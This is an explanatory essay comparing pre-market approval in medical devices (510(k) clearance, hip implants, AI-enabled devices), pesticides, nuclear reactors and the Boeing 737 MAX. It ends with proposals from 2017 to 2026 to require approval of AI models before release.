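In the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, Congress extended the FDA's control over devices and divided them into three classes by risk. The table draws mainly on *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), a study by an economist at Indiana University.

| Class | Example | What the maker usually needs | Share of device types | Average cost of meeting FDA requirements |
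|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Toothbrush | Registration | 41% | not given |
| II (moderate risk) | Infusion pump | Clearance | 56% | $24m |
| III (high risk) | Pacemaker | Approval | 2% | $75m |

The cost figures come from a 2010 survey of 204 companies, mostly young ones. The companies reported their own spending and had some interest in making the rules look expensive.

Approval of a class III device works much like drug approval and requires clinical evidence. To get clearance, also known as 510(k) after a section of the law, a company only has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. Devices on sale in 1976 became the first predicates, although many had never been tested in a trial. A cleared device may differ from its predicate more than a generic drug may differ from the original.

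A new kind of device with no predicate goes into class III automatically, even if it seems fairly harmless. Since 1997, companies have been able to ask the FDA to put such a device in a lower class through a procedure called De Novo.

### How small differences added up in hip implants

In an artificial hip, a ball on the thigh bone turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. Some makers used metal for both surfaces, expecting the joint to wear more slowly and dislocate less often. Surgeons implanted more than a million of these joints worldwide, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*.

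DePuy introduced its ASR artificial hip design in 2004, and in July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL cup system without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint replacement registry reported that patients with the device needed repeat surgery unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients with the device had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

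*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR XL's predicates, and their own predicates, back more than fifty years through 95 devices. A company could claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices, so a new hip could combine parts that no earlier hip had combined.

Metal-on-metal hips were class III devices and should have needed full approval. But the law let types of class III device from before 1976 go through clearance until the FDA wrote approval rules for them or moved them to a lower class. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for dealing with the remaining types, and in December 2012 the agency still had 19 to deal with. It began requiring approval for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

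The FDA could clear a device on very little evidence. The summary for a Biomet hip system it cleared in 2004 lists "None provided" for both clinical and non-clinical testing.

A trial could have exposed the ASR XL's fault before it went on sale. At the registries' rates, 200 patients given the ASR XL would have needed about 26 repeat operations within five years, compared with about 6 for 200 patients given other hips. But requiring five-year trials would have delayed every better hip too. Registry data revealed the fault without delaying any device, but only after many patients had received the implant.

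Other devices have long chains of predicates too, including surgical meshes, which surgeons use to support weak tissue. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Suppose each version of a device has a 5% shorter lifespan than the one before, which a reviewer might not notice. After seven generations, the device's lifespan would be 30% shorter than the original's, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

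Critics call this drift predicate creep. A company can cite a predicate that its maker has recalled, as long as the FDA did not order the device off the market and no court ruled against it. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* estimates that about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate.

### More patents and more new firms

Rogers studied two ways the FDA relaxed its rules for medical devices. The FDA moved twelve device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from class III to class II on its own initiative, so new versions needed clearance instead of approval. In 1996 and 1998 it moved many simpler types, such as ventilator tubing, from class II to class I, so companies could sell new versions without clearance.

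Rogers compared each type of device that moved with types that did not, much as Yin compared rare diseases with slightly more common ones. If patents on one type rise from 8 to 25 a year after the change, while patents on similar types rise from 8 to 13, Rogers would attribute 12 of the 17 extra patents to the rule change. Rogers used three comparison groups: types with similar records before the change, types that treat similar conditions, and types whose rules the FDA relaxed only later.

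The table uses the first comparison group. "Uncertain" marks changes that missed the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance.

| Per device type per year | Before move from III to II | Change relative to comparison group | Before move from II to I | Change relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | no data | no data |
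| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

Replacing approval with clearance had the larger effect on innovation. Patents rose by about 140%, and the number of new devices rose roughly fourfold. Later inventors also cited the new patents more often, so companies were not just filing more trivial ones. The number of firms submitting their first device to the FDA rose by 600%, from about one every fourteen years to one every two years for each device type.

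Firms with the least experience of FDA reviews responded most, increasing their submissions by about 850%, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50%. Rogers looked at 20 new makers of spinal implants to check whether big companies had simply set up subsidiaries, and found that only one was a subsidiary.

Weaker rules attracted new firms, which counts against the idea that strict review supports a market by giving buyers confidence. But doctors had used these types of device for years and could judge them partly from experience, which they cannot do with an entirely new drug.

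The FDA took about ten years to relax the rules for daily-wear contact lenses. The data showing that the lenses were safe enough was in companies' confidential approval files, and officials could not use it publicly. When trial results stay confidential, a regulator may have good evidence for a lighter rule but be unable to act on it. After the FDA relaxed the rules, one company obtained a lens patent worth an estimated $930 million.

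After devices moved to class I, the price of outpatient procedures that used them fell by about 27%. Rogers reports the fall as 32%, but that figure is the change in the logarithm of the price. This estimate covers 15 device types that a language model matched to medical procedures. When human experts did the matching, the fall was about 13%. Prices did not clearly change after devices moved to class II.

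### What happened to injuries

Rogers writes in the summary that serious injuries did not increase, but reported hospitalisations rose after device types moved from class III to class II. The increase was about three a year for each device type and was statistically significant in the preferred comparison. The other two comparisons gave similar but less precise estimates. So many new devices came out that more patients may have used them, so the risk to each patient may not have risen. Rogers could link only three of the twelve device types to procedure records, too few to check this.

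The fall of 1.8 a year in reports of hospitalisation after the moves to class I is relative to the comparison types, since reports could not fall that far from an average of 0.14. Reports for the comparison types rose by more than 1.6 a year, and those for the exempted types did not rise as much. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first exemptions took effect, and Rogers acknowledges that this probably exaggerates the early difference.

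Other evidence suggests that the exempted devices became safer. Reports from people other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group. For the device types that Rogers could link to procedures, the improvement remained after Rogers adjusted for how often doctors used them. Starting about seven years after the exemptions, companies recalled the exempted devices about half as often as the comparison devices.

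### Did lawsuits replace the rule?

Rogers's main explanation is that companies took more care because they became easier to sue. Federal law stops states from adding their own safety requirements to the FDA's, and courts can treat a jury's verdict that a device's design was unsafe as such a requirement. Some kinds of FDA review can therefore protect a company from lawsuits.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a cleared pacemaker because the FDA had compared it with older devices but had not required a particular safe design that a verdict could contradict. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which involved a balloon catheter, the Court blocked most such claims over approved devices because a company has to make an approved device the way the FDA approved it. Patients with the riskiest devices therefore have the least access to the courts, in exchange for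 a stricter review beforehand.

A cleared device may still have legal protection if the FDA has written special safety rules for its type, which the agency typically does when it moves a type from class III to class II. Class I devices usually have no such protection. According to Rogers, many courts in the 1990s accepted clearance as a defence, so a company lost that defence when the FDA exempted its device from clearance.

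The threat of damages should motivate large companies more than small ones. Suppose a device has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $200,000 safety feature would halve that chance. A company with $500 million in assets would save $500,000 in expected damages by adding the feature. A company with $5 million can lose only $5 million before it goes bankrupt, so the feature would save it just $25,000 and the company has no financial reason to add it. Consistent with this, Rogers found that large firms' patents began to mention safety much more often after the exemptions, while small firms changed less and their injury record improved less.

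A second test comes from 2015, when the FDA exempted more than 200 further device types. By then most of them had no special protection from lawsuits, so their makers' liability hardly changed. Patenting by new firms nearly doubled within two years, but injuries and recalls did not change noticeably. This fits the liability explanation. It also weakens the rival explanation in Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), that innovation itself makes devices safer and that the equivalence test ties companies to old technology. If that were the main cause, the burst of innovation after 2015 should have improved safety too, although any improvement may take longer to appear than the eight years the data cover.

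The timing of the court rulings complicates Rogers's liability explanation. *Lohr* had already weakened the legal protection of cleared devices in 1996, so makers of the devices that the FDA exempted in 1998 had less legal protection to lose. *Lohr* itself might have made companies more careful, regardless of what the FDA did. But exempted types also improved relative to types that still needed clearance until 2019, and *Lohr* should have affected both, although this comparison is less precise. Liability probably explains part of the improvement, but the evidence does not show how much.

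The 2015 result may be more useful to regulators because it suggests that dropping clearance for simple, familiar devices can bring in new firms without measurable harm, even when liability stays the same. If a regulator wants to rely on lawsuits, Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry insurance, which would give the insurer a financial reason to check the device.

### Why other devices might respond differently

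The FDA relaxed the rules for devices it expected to be safe, so the results do not show that it could safely do the same for all devices. For the 1998 exemptions, it looked for device types with no recent reported deaths and well-understood risks, where users would notice a change to the device or the change was unlikely to add danger. Rogers accepts this limit and adds that the results concern improvements to established devices, not radically new ones.

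Rogers also tries to estimate when a device type is ready for lighter rules. Older types had better safety results after moving to a lower class, and the fitted lines suggest thresholds of about 30 years since introduction for a move from class III to II and 63 years for a move from II to I. More than 80% of class III types have passed 30 years. But few types moved from III to II, and for moves from II to I, one version of the relationship could easily be due to chance. Age is also a poor measure of how well a product is understood, as shown by the ASR XL, whose ancestry went back more than fifty years.

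Evidence from riskier devices supports stricter testing. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared the European Union with the United States, which required more testing before sale, and found signs that doctors learned valuable information about device quality from the stricter tests. The two studies need not conflict, since Rogers looked mostly at devices whose faults were already known, and there is less to learn from testing a familiar product.

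### The first company waits longest

When a regulator first sees a new kind of device, it has to work out what evidence to ask for. The company that submits the first one bears the cost of the delay, and later companies can learn from its experience for free. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School measured the delay in a 2017 study of thirty years of FDA data. The first device of its kind spent about 34% longer in the approval process than the next company's version, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

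The extra wait equalled 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which makes sense because a company with one product has no income from other products while it waits.

Stern found that approval delays had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they shortened once the FDA published clear guidelines. The pioneer's disadvantage therefore seems to come partly from not knowing what the FDA requires. Stern suggests that the FDA publish guidance sooner, which would reduce this uncertainty without lowering the standard of evidence, although the FDA can't write guidance for a device that nobody has imagined yet.

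### Software that changes after authorisation

A company can update medical software every month, whereas a hip implant stays the same after surgery. Significant changes to software generally require a new submission to the FDA. For software that uses AI, the FDA can now instead authorise some future changes in advance, under a predetermined change control plan.

The company's original application includes a plan that states which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might let the company retrain the program on images from new scanners if the new version still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could release a version that met both conditions without another application, but the plan would not cover a version that found only 88%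 of the strokes. If the plan covered only strokes, the company would also need a new submission to use the program to detect tumours.

The test scans matter as much as the threshold. If the company tries twenty versions on the same scans, one may pass by luck, so a good plan would require new scans.

The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024) and issued a further version in August 2025. A company can submit a plan with an application for approval, clearance or De Novo classification (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan works only for changes the company can describe in advance, which is easier to do for a program that reads one kind of scan than for a general-purpose AI model.

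By September 2026 the FDA had listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA had cleared 1,553 of the 1,614 (96%) as substantially equivalent to an earlier device, and only 21 had gone through full approval. Most medical AI therefore reaches patients by the same route as the hip implants, and small changes from one version to the next could add up in the same way.

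The FDA has refused to loosen the rules further for some AI devices. In April 2026 it rejected a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to make it easier for large developers to bring AI devices to market (Aguilar 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*).

### The 2026 proposals for generative AI

None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, which produces new text or images. Two programs that draft reports on chest X-rays received "breakthrough" status in 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The status brings more help from the FDA but does not permit their sale.

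In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might judge medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a company can't test every case, because users can ask a generative program almost anything and it may give different answers to similar questions. The FDA paper would rate a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor would be rated less risky than one that orders treatment by itself.

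The FDA is also considering testing these programs somewhat as medical schools test doctors. A program would first take broad tests of its clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The company would then show that the program works in realistic conditions, perhaps by running it on past patients' records or alongside doctors without affecting care, and sometimes in a full trial. The comparison with doctors is imperfect because examiners know roughly what a person who passes a medical exam can do in a clinic, whereas a program might pass the same exam and fail at something no doctor would get wrong. Most of the assurance would therefore have to come from the tests in realistic conditions.

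Many medical software products rely on a general-purpose model from another company. One idea in the paper is to let that company file information about its model with the FDA. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective. A small device maker might save some work, but it would remain responsible for a model it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

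The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Drug companies' record on the studies they promised to do after approval is a reason for caution. Software can log every answer it gives, which should make monitoring cheaper, but someone still has to find out which answers were wrong. Hip registries could identify failing implants because repeat operations are easy to count, whereas a missed diagnosis may not come to light for years.

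In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two-part measure of risk but wants the FDA to refine it. The discussion paper does not bind the agency, which plans to issue formal guidance later. Guidance may not be enough, because the doctor-style tests and the rest of the approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*.

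## Pesticides, nuclear reactors and airliners: approval outside medicine

Companies also need a regulator's permission to sell pesticides, nuclear reactors and airliners. In all three industries the company produces most of the safety evidence, as drug companies do. The industries differ in who checks that evidence, who pays for the checking and how the company recovers its costs. Pesticide makers can charge rivals for using their test results. Reactor designers pay the regulator by the hour and have few sales over which to spread the cost. Aircraft manufacturers do much of the regulator's checking themselves. This arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

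### Sharing the cost of pesticide tests

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides in the United States under a 1947 law, FIFRA. Bergeson and Hutton (2005) explain in *FIFRA* that the first company to apply for a pesticide, or for a new use of one, has to test it. The EPA uses the results to judge whether the product would pose an unreasonable risk, and the company can't sell it until the agency registers it.

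A rival that later wants to sell the same pesticide would waste money by repeating the tests. Generic drug makers can rely on the original trials for free once the developer's exclusivity ends, but pesticide law adds a stage in between. For ten years after the EPA first registers a new active ingredient, no other company may use the developer's data without permission. After that, a rival may cite the data without permission but must offer to pay for it. The payment requirement ends 15 years after the developer submitted the data, according to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021). If the EPA took two years to register a pesticide, rivals would need permission to use the data until 12 years after submission, would have to offer payment until year 15, and could use it for free afterwards.

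The law requires reasonable compensation but gives no formula for it. The two companies can agree on a price or leave it to binding arbitration. *Think Before You Cite*, a guide from the law firm Taft, warns that a company may not know how much it will owe when it decides to cite the data.

The formula for splitting test costs can determine whether a rival enters the market. Suppose the tests cost $20 million, and a rival expects to take a tenth of the market and make $1 million a year in profit. The rival would owe $10 million, or ten years of profit, if arbitrators split the cost equally, but $2 million, or two years of profit, if they split it by sales. Arbitrators may also charge the rival for the time it saves by not repeating the tests. In an early dispute, they ordered the chemical company PPG to pay half of Stauffer's testing costs plus a royalty on PPG's sales.

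Developers challenged the scheme in court. In *Mobay Chemical Corp. v. Costle* (1981), a federal court in Pennsylvania called a developer's complaints understandable but refused to block the scheme. The Supreme Court upheld the arbitration system in 1985. Developers can also enforce arbitration awards in court, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002).

It is hard to tell how compensation has affected entry and new products, because Congress applied it to the whole industry at once, as it did with the 1962 drug law. Michael Ollinger and Jorge Fernandez-Cornejo, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, concluded in 1995 that pesticide regulation as a whole had led companies to develop fewer new products but less toxic ones, and had favoured large firms over small ones. Their result doesn't isolate the effect of compensation. An unpredictable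 bill probably deters small rivals most, since a large company can survive a high award. But the scheme lets rivals in sooner than 15 years of full exclusivity would.

Compensation also helps with old products that several companies already sell, for which exclusivity works badly. In the earlier example of an old pill, the company that paid for the $10 million trial needed 25 years to recover its money. If all five makers had shared the cost equally, each would have needed five years. The EPA can get pesticide makers to share costs because it can demand new tests of a product already on sale and suspend the registration of any maker that neither tests nor contributes. Cost sharing would work less well for the pill, because doctors could still prescribe pills for the new use from a maker that hadn't paid.

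Pesticides for crops grown on a small area present the same problem as drugs for rare diseases, because sales may not justify the tests. A developer gets one more year of exclusive data use for every three of these "minor uses" it registers within seven years, up to three extra years. The extension applies to the pesticide's original data, so a company with large sales to maize farmers has a reason to test its product on herbs too. A company with a less popular pesticide gains much less, even if herb growers need its product more.

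### NuScale's half-billion-dollar application

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, charges applicants for its staff's time at a single hourly rate. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group, argues that this deters new designs, and contrasts it with the mix of public and private money that pays for drug reviews.

NuScale, an Oregon company, designed a small reactor that a factory could build and a power plant could install in groups. It began working towards approval in 2008 and applied in 2016, according to thinc.blog (2023). The NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the commission certified the design in January 2023. It was the seventh design cleared for use in the country, and the other six were large conventional reactors, according to Fortune (2023).

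NuScale said in 2020 that it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on the application, according to Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. When NuScale applied, the NRC charged $258 an hour and the expected bill for the review was $45 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gov't Applications To Design New Nuclear Plants Are 12,000 Pages Long*. That is about 9% of the total. The NRC's *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015) similarly attributes most of an $800 million estimate for another type of reactor to the designer's own development and testing. The agency had a reason to play down its fees, but fees are also a small share of the cost of developing a drug. Designers would have to do some of this work even without a regulator, because no utility would buy a reactor that might not run.

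Certifying a reactor design does not give its designer a period of exclusivity. It may even help competitors, since later applicants can learn from the first one's review, as they can with medical devices. But reactor designers do have patents and trade secrets, and a reactor is much harder to copy than a pill.

The larger problem is the number of sales. NuScale's first customer, a Utah-based group of public utilities, planned a plant estimated to cost $9.3 billion. If NuScale had sold only that plant, its $500 million would have added about 5% to the cost. Spread over ten plants, it would have added about half a percent to each.

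NuScale and its customer cancelled the Utah project in November 2023, before construction had begun. By then the government had committed $232.8 million of the up to $1.355 billion it had promised over ten years, according to *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. But the expected price of the plant's electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, which the backers blamed largely on the cost of steel and borrowing, and too few utilities had signed up to buy it.

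The utilities had also switched to a more powerful version of the reactor than the one the NRC had certified, so NuScale had to apply again. The NRC approved the new version in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule. NuScale had spent 15 years getting a design certified that its first customer no longer planned to build, whereas a drug company that wins approval usually has patients waiting for the drug.

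### How much regulation adds to the cost of a reactor

In his May 2025 executive order on the NRC, President Trump blamed the regulator for the decline in new reactors. According to the order, the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. Joe Dominguez, whose company Constellation runs more reactors than any other in the country, said at the signing that regulatory delay was the industry's biggest problem (NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*). But the reactor that Constellation is preparing to restart at Three Mile Island closed for economic reasons, and cheap natural gas has hurt the whole industry. The decline in new reactors, like the fall in new drugs after the 1962 rules, may therefore have several causes.

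The NRC's fees and the cost of an application are too small to explain why reactors are so expensive. Safety rules could add much more to construction costs, because they require thicker walls, backup systems and more inspections. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT estimated in 2020 that the cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. They also found that workers at recent sites accomplished as little as a thirteenth of what the industry expected. Poor management seems to explain much of this shortfall, although inspections and paperwork may explain some of it.

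Delays also cost more the later they come, because more money has already been spent. If NuScale has spent $500 million and investors want a 10.5% return, another year of review before construction costs about $53 million. If a utility has built a $9.3 billion plant and has to wait a year to switch it on, the delay costs almost $1 billion. Regulators who changed the rules while plants were under construction, as the NRC did after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, could therefore do much more financial damage than slow reviewers. Certifying designs in advance reduces that risk. Regulation probably explains a substantial share of reactor costs, but the evidence does not show that it caused most of the increase.

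### Faster reactor reviews since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut licensing fees for advanced reactors and authorised prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). The prizes could repay the fees of the first companies to license certain kinds of reactor, which would offset some of the disadvantage of going first. The fee cut removed overheads from the hourly rate, which more than halved it. On the bill NuScale expected, that would have saved about $25 million, or 5% of what the company spent.

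The 2025 order went further by telling the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cap the hourly fees it collects, so the agency would lose revenue if a review ran over. It also gave the NRC 18 months, until November 2026, to rewrite its regulations.

Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes the order's first-year results. The NRC granted the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming, and finished a new licensing framework 21 months before Congress's deadline. The agency normally completes three to six rules a year but had 33 under way. By May 2026 it had finished five of the 27 it planned under the order, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would be late.

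The order does not fully explain the faster decisions. TerraPower had applied more than a year before President Trump signed it, and the NRC had nearly finished reviewing NuScale's second design by then. No company has yet taken a reactor from application to operation under the new rules, so it is too early to say whether they will lead to more reactors.

The NRC issued two further rules in the autumn. One sets new deadlines, from December 2026, for hearings in which opponents contest a licence (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)). The other, finished in October, lets companies reuse test results from reactors they build for the energy and defence departments. In August the Army had awarded five companies up to $2.2 billion for such reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. When companies reuse those results, the public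 has paid for much of their evidence, as it did with Moderna's vaccine.

Critics of the data rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the NRC that the rule could weaken independent civilian oversight because some military data may be secret. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet every existing requirement. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also reports that the agency is losing experienced staff and that the proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more jobs. The NRC is trying to speed up with fewer staff, whereas the FDA became faster largely by hiring reviewers.

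Drugs approved just before a deadline turned out to have more safety problems, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that a similar comparison would be almost impossible. Suppose a careful review leaves each reactor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a rushed review triples that. Fifty reactors with rushed reviews would together average one serious accident about every 670 years. The NRC would have to detect a decline in quality from small faults and near misses, which requires experienced inspectors like those it is losing.

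### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new aircraft design without charging the manufacturer. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives assess on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs meet the rules. They know the aircraft better than most officials could, but Boeing pays them and has power over their careers.

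The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing developed it to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and airlines wanted to use their existing 737 pilots without expensive retraining. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

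The MAX's larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the plane into a dive.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The rules did not require Boeing to report it.

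Boeing employees agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an existing system. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and an authorised representative accepted the plan. Boeing also rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed check, partly because it might have led to simulator training. In March 2016, managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign, though the committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

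The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than twenty times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before the plane crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

Other investigators found many of the same faults as the committee, whose conclusion might reflect its members' politics. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the delegation system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing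 had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

Fear of losses did not prevent the mistake. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. Requiring simulator training might have meant paying Southwest $400 million, so avoiding it made financial sense only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 2%. Boeing's managers probably thought the chance was far lower, because the people making decisions did not have all the facts. The chief project engineer told investigators that he had approved the stronger MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor.

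Delegation did not always lead to results like this. Deaths per passenger on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the twenty years before 2018, while the FAA delegated a great deal of work. Manufacturers and airlines also learn quickly from accidents, because investigators can usually establish why a plane crashed. The MAX case suggests that delegation is most dangerous when a familiar product contains something new. A manufacturer can rely largely on an older aircraft's certification when it seeks approval for an updated version, much as makers of metal hips relied on older devices, so it has a financial reason to present new features as old ones.

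### The 2020 reform and its limits

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act as its representatives, and it can't delegate the assessment of critical new features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with the representatives' work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

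The law leaves delegation in place, and replacing delegation would require the FAA to hire many more engineers at public expense. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule that sets how much of a changed aircraft the FAA must examine again.

The FAA has since let Boeing resume a different task, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished plane needs to confirm it is safe to operate. The agency stopped Boeing from issuing these for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks. It let Boeing issue all of them again from July 2026.

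Few regulators have compared delegated and official checks so directly. But Boeing knew in which weeks it was doing the checks itself, and it had a strong reason to be careful while the FAA was watching. The comparison also covered factory work, whereas a design fault caused the MAX crashes.

### Features shared with drug regulation

Drugs, pesticides, nuclear reactors and airliners all require regulatory approval, but only the rules for drugs and pesticides also protect the developer's data from rivals. Those are the two industries where a competitor can cheaply copy a product once someone else has proved it safe.

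| Feature | Drugs | Pesticides | Reactors | Airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator can refuse the product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who produces the evidence | Developer | First applicant | Designer, sometimes with public money | Manufacturer |
| Who checks it | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator and manufacturer's own staff |
| Who pays for the review | Companies and taxpayers | Companies and taxpayers | Applicant, by the hour | Taxpayers, plus the manufacturer for delegated work |
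| Exclusive use of the data | Yes, for a fixed period | Yes, usually ten years | No | No |
| Rivals pay towards the tests | No | Yes, after the exclusive period | No | No |
| Sales over which to spread the cost | Often millions of doses | Many farms and seasons | A few plants | Hundreds or thousands of planes |

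## Proposals to approve AI models before release, 2017 to 2026

No US law requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it releases an AI model. Lawyers, researchers and executives have proposed such a law since at least 2017, usually with the FDA as their example. In June 2026 the government set up a voluntary testing scheme, and ten days later its use of export controls forced a new model off the market. Most of the bills now before Congress or in draft would let the government stop a dangerous model but would not make developers wait for permission.

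### From algorithms to large models

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency for machine-learning programs whose behaviour even their makers find hard to predict or explain. The agency would set standards for these programs and approve the riskiest ones before sale.

The idea reached a wider audience in May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Altman suggested licensing companies that build models above some level of capability. Marcus suggested a safety review of each model before wide release, like the FDA's. Unlike Marcus's review, a license would let a company release successive models without seeking approval for each one.

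Two research groups then studied the FDA in more detail. In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain proposed that regulators check models at several points during development and after release, and that developers bear the burden of proof. In 2024, the AI Now Institute was less sure that the whole system would work for AI. It thought the FDA's most useful lesson was how to make companies produce information, much as Eisenberg had argued about drug trials.

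### "Just like an FDA drug"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release such models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

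The government had few people to judge such proof. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, had about 30 staff and had completed 40 evaluations, according to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*. A think tank close to the administration said CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2024, about as much as the FDA collects in fees from six or seven drug applications.

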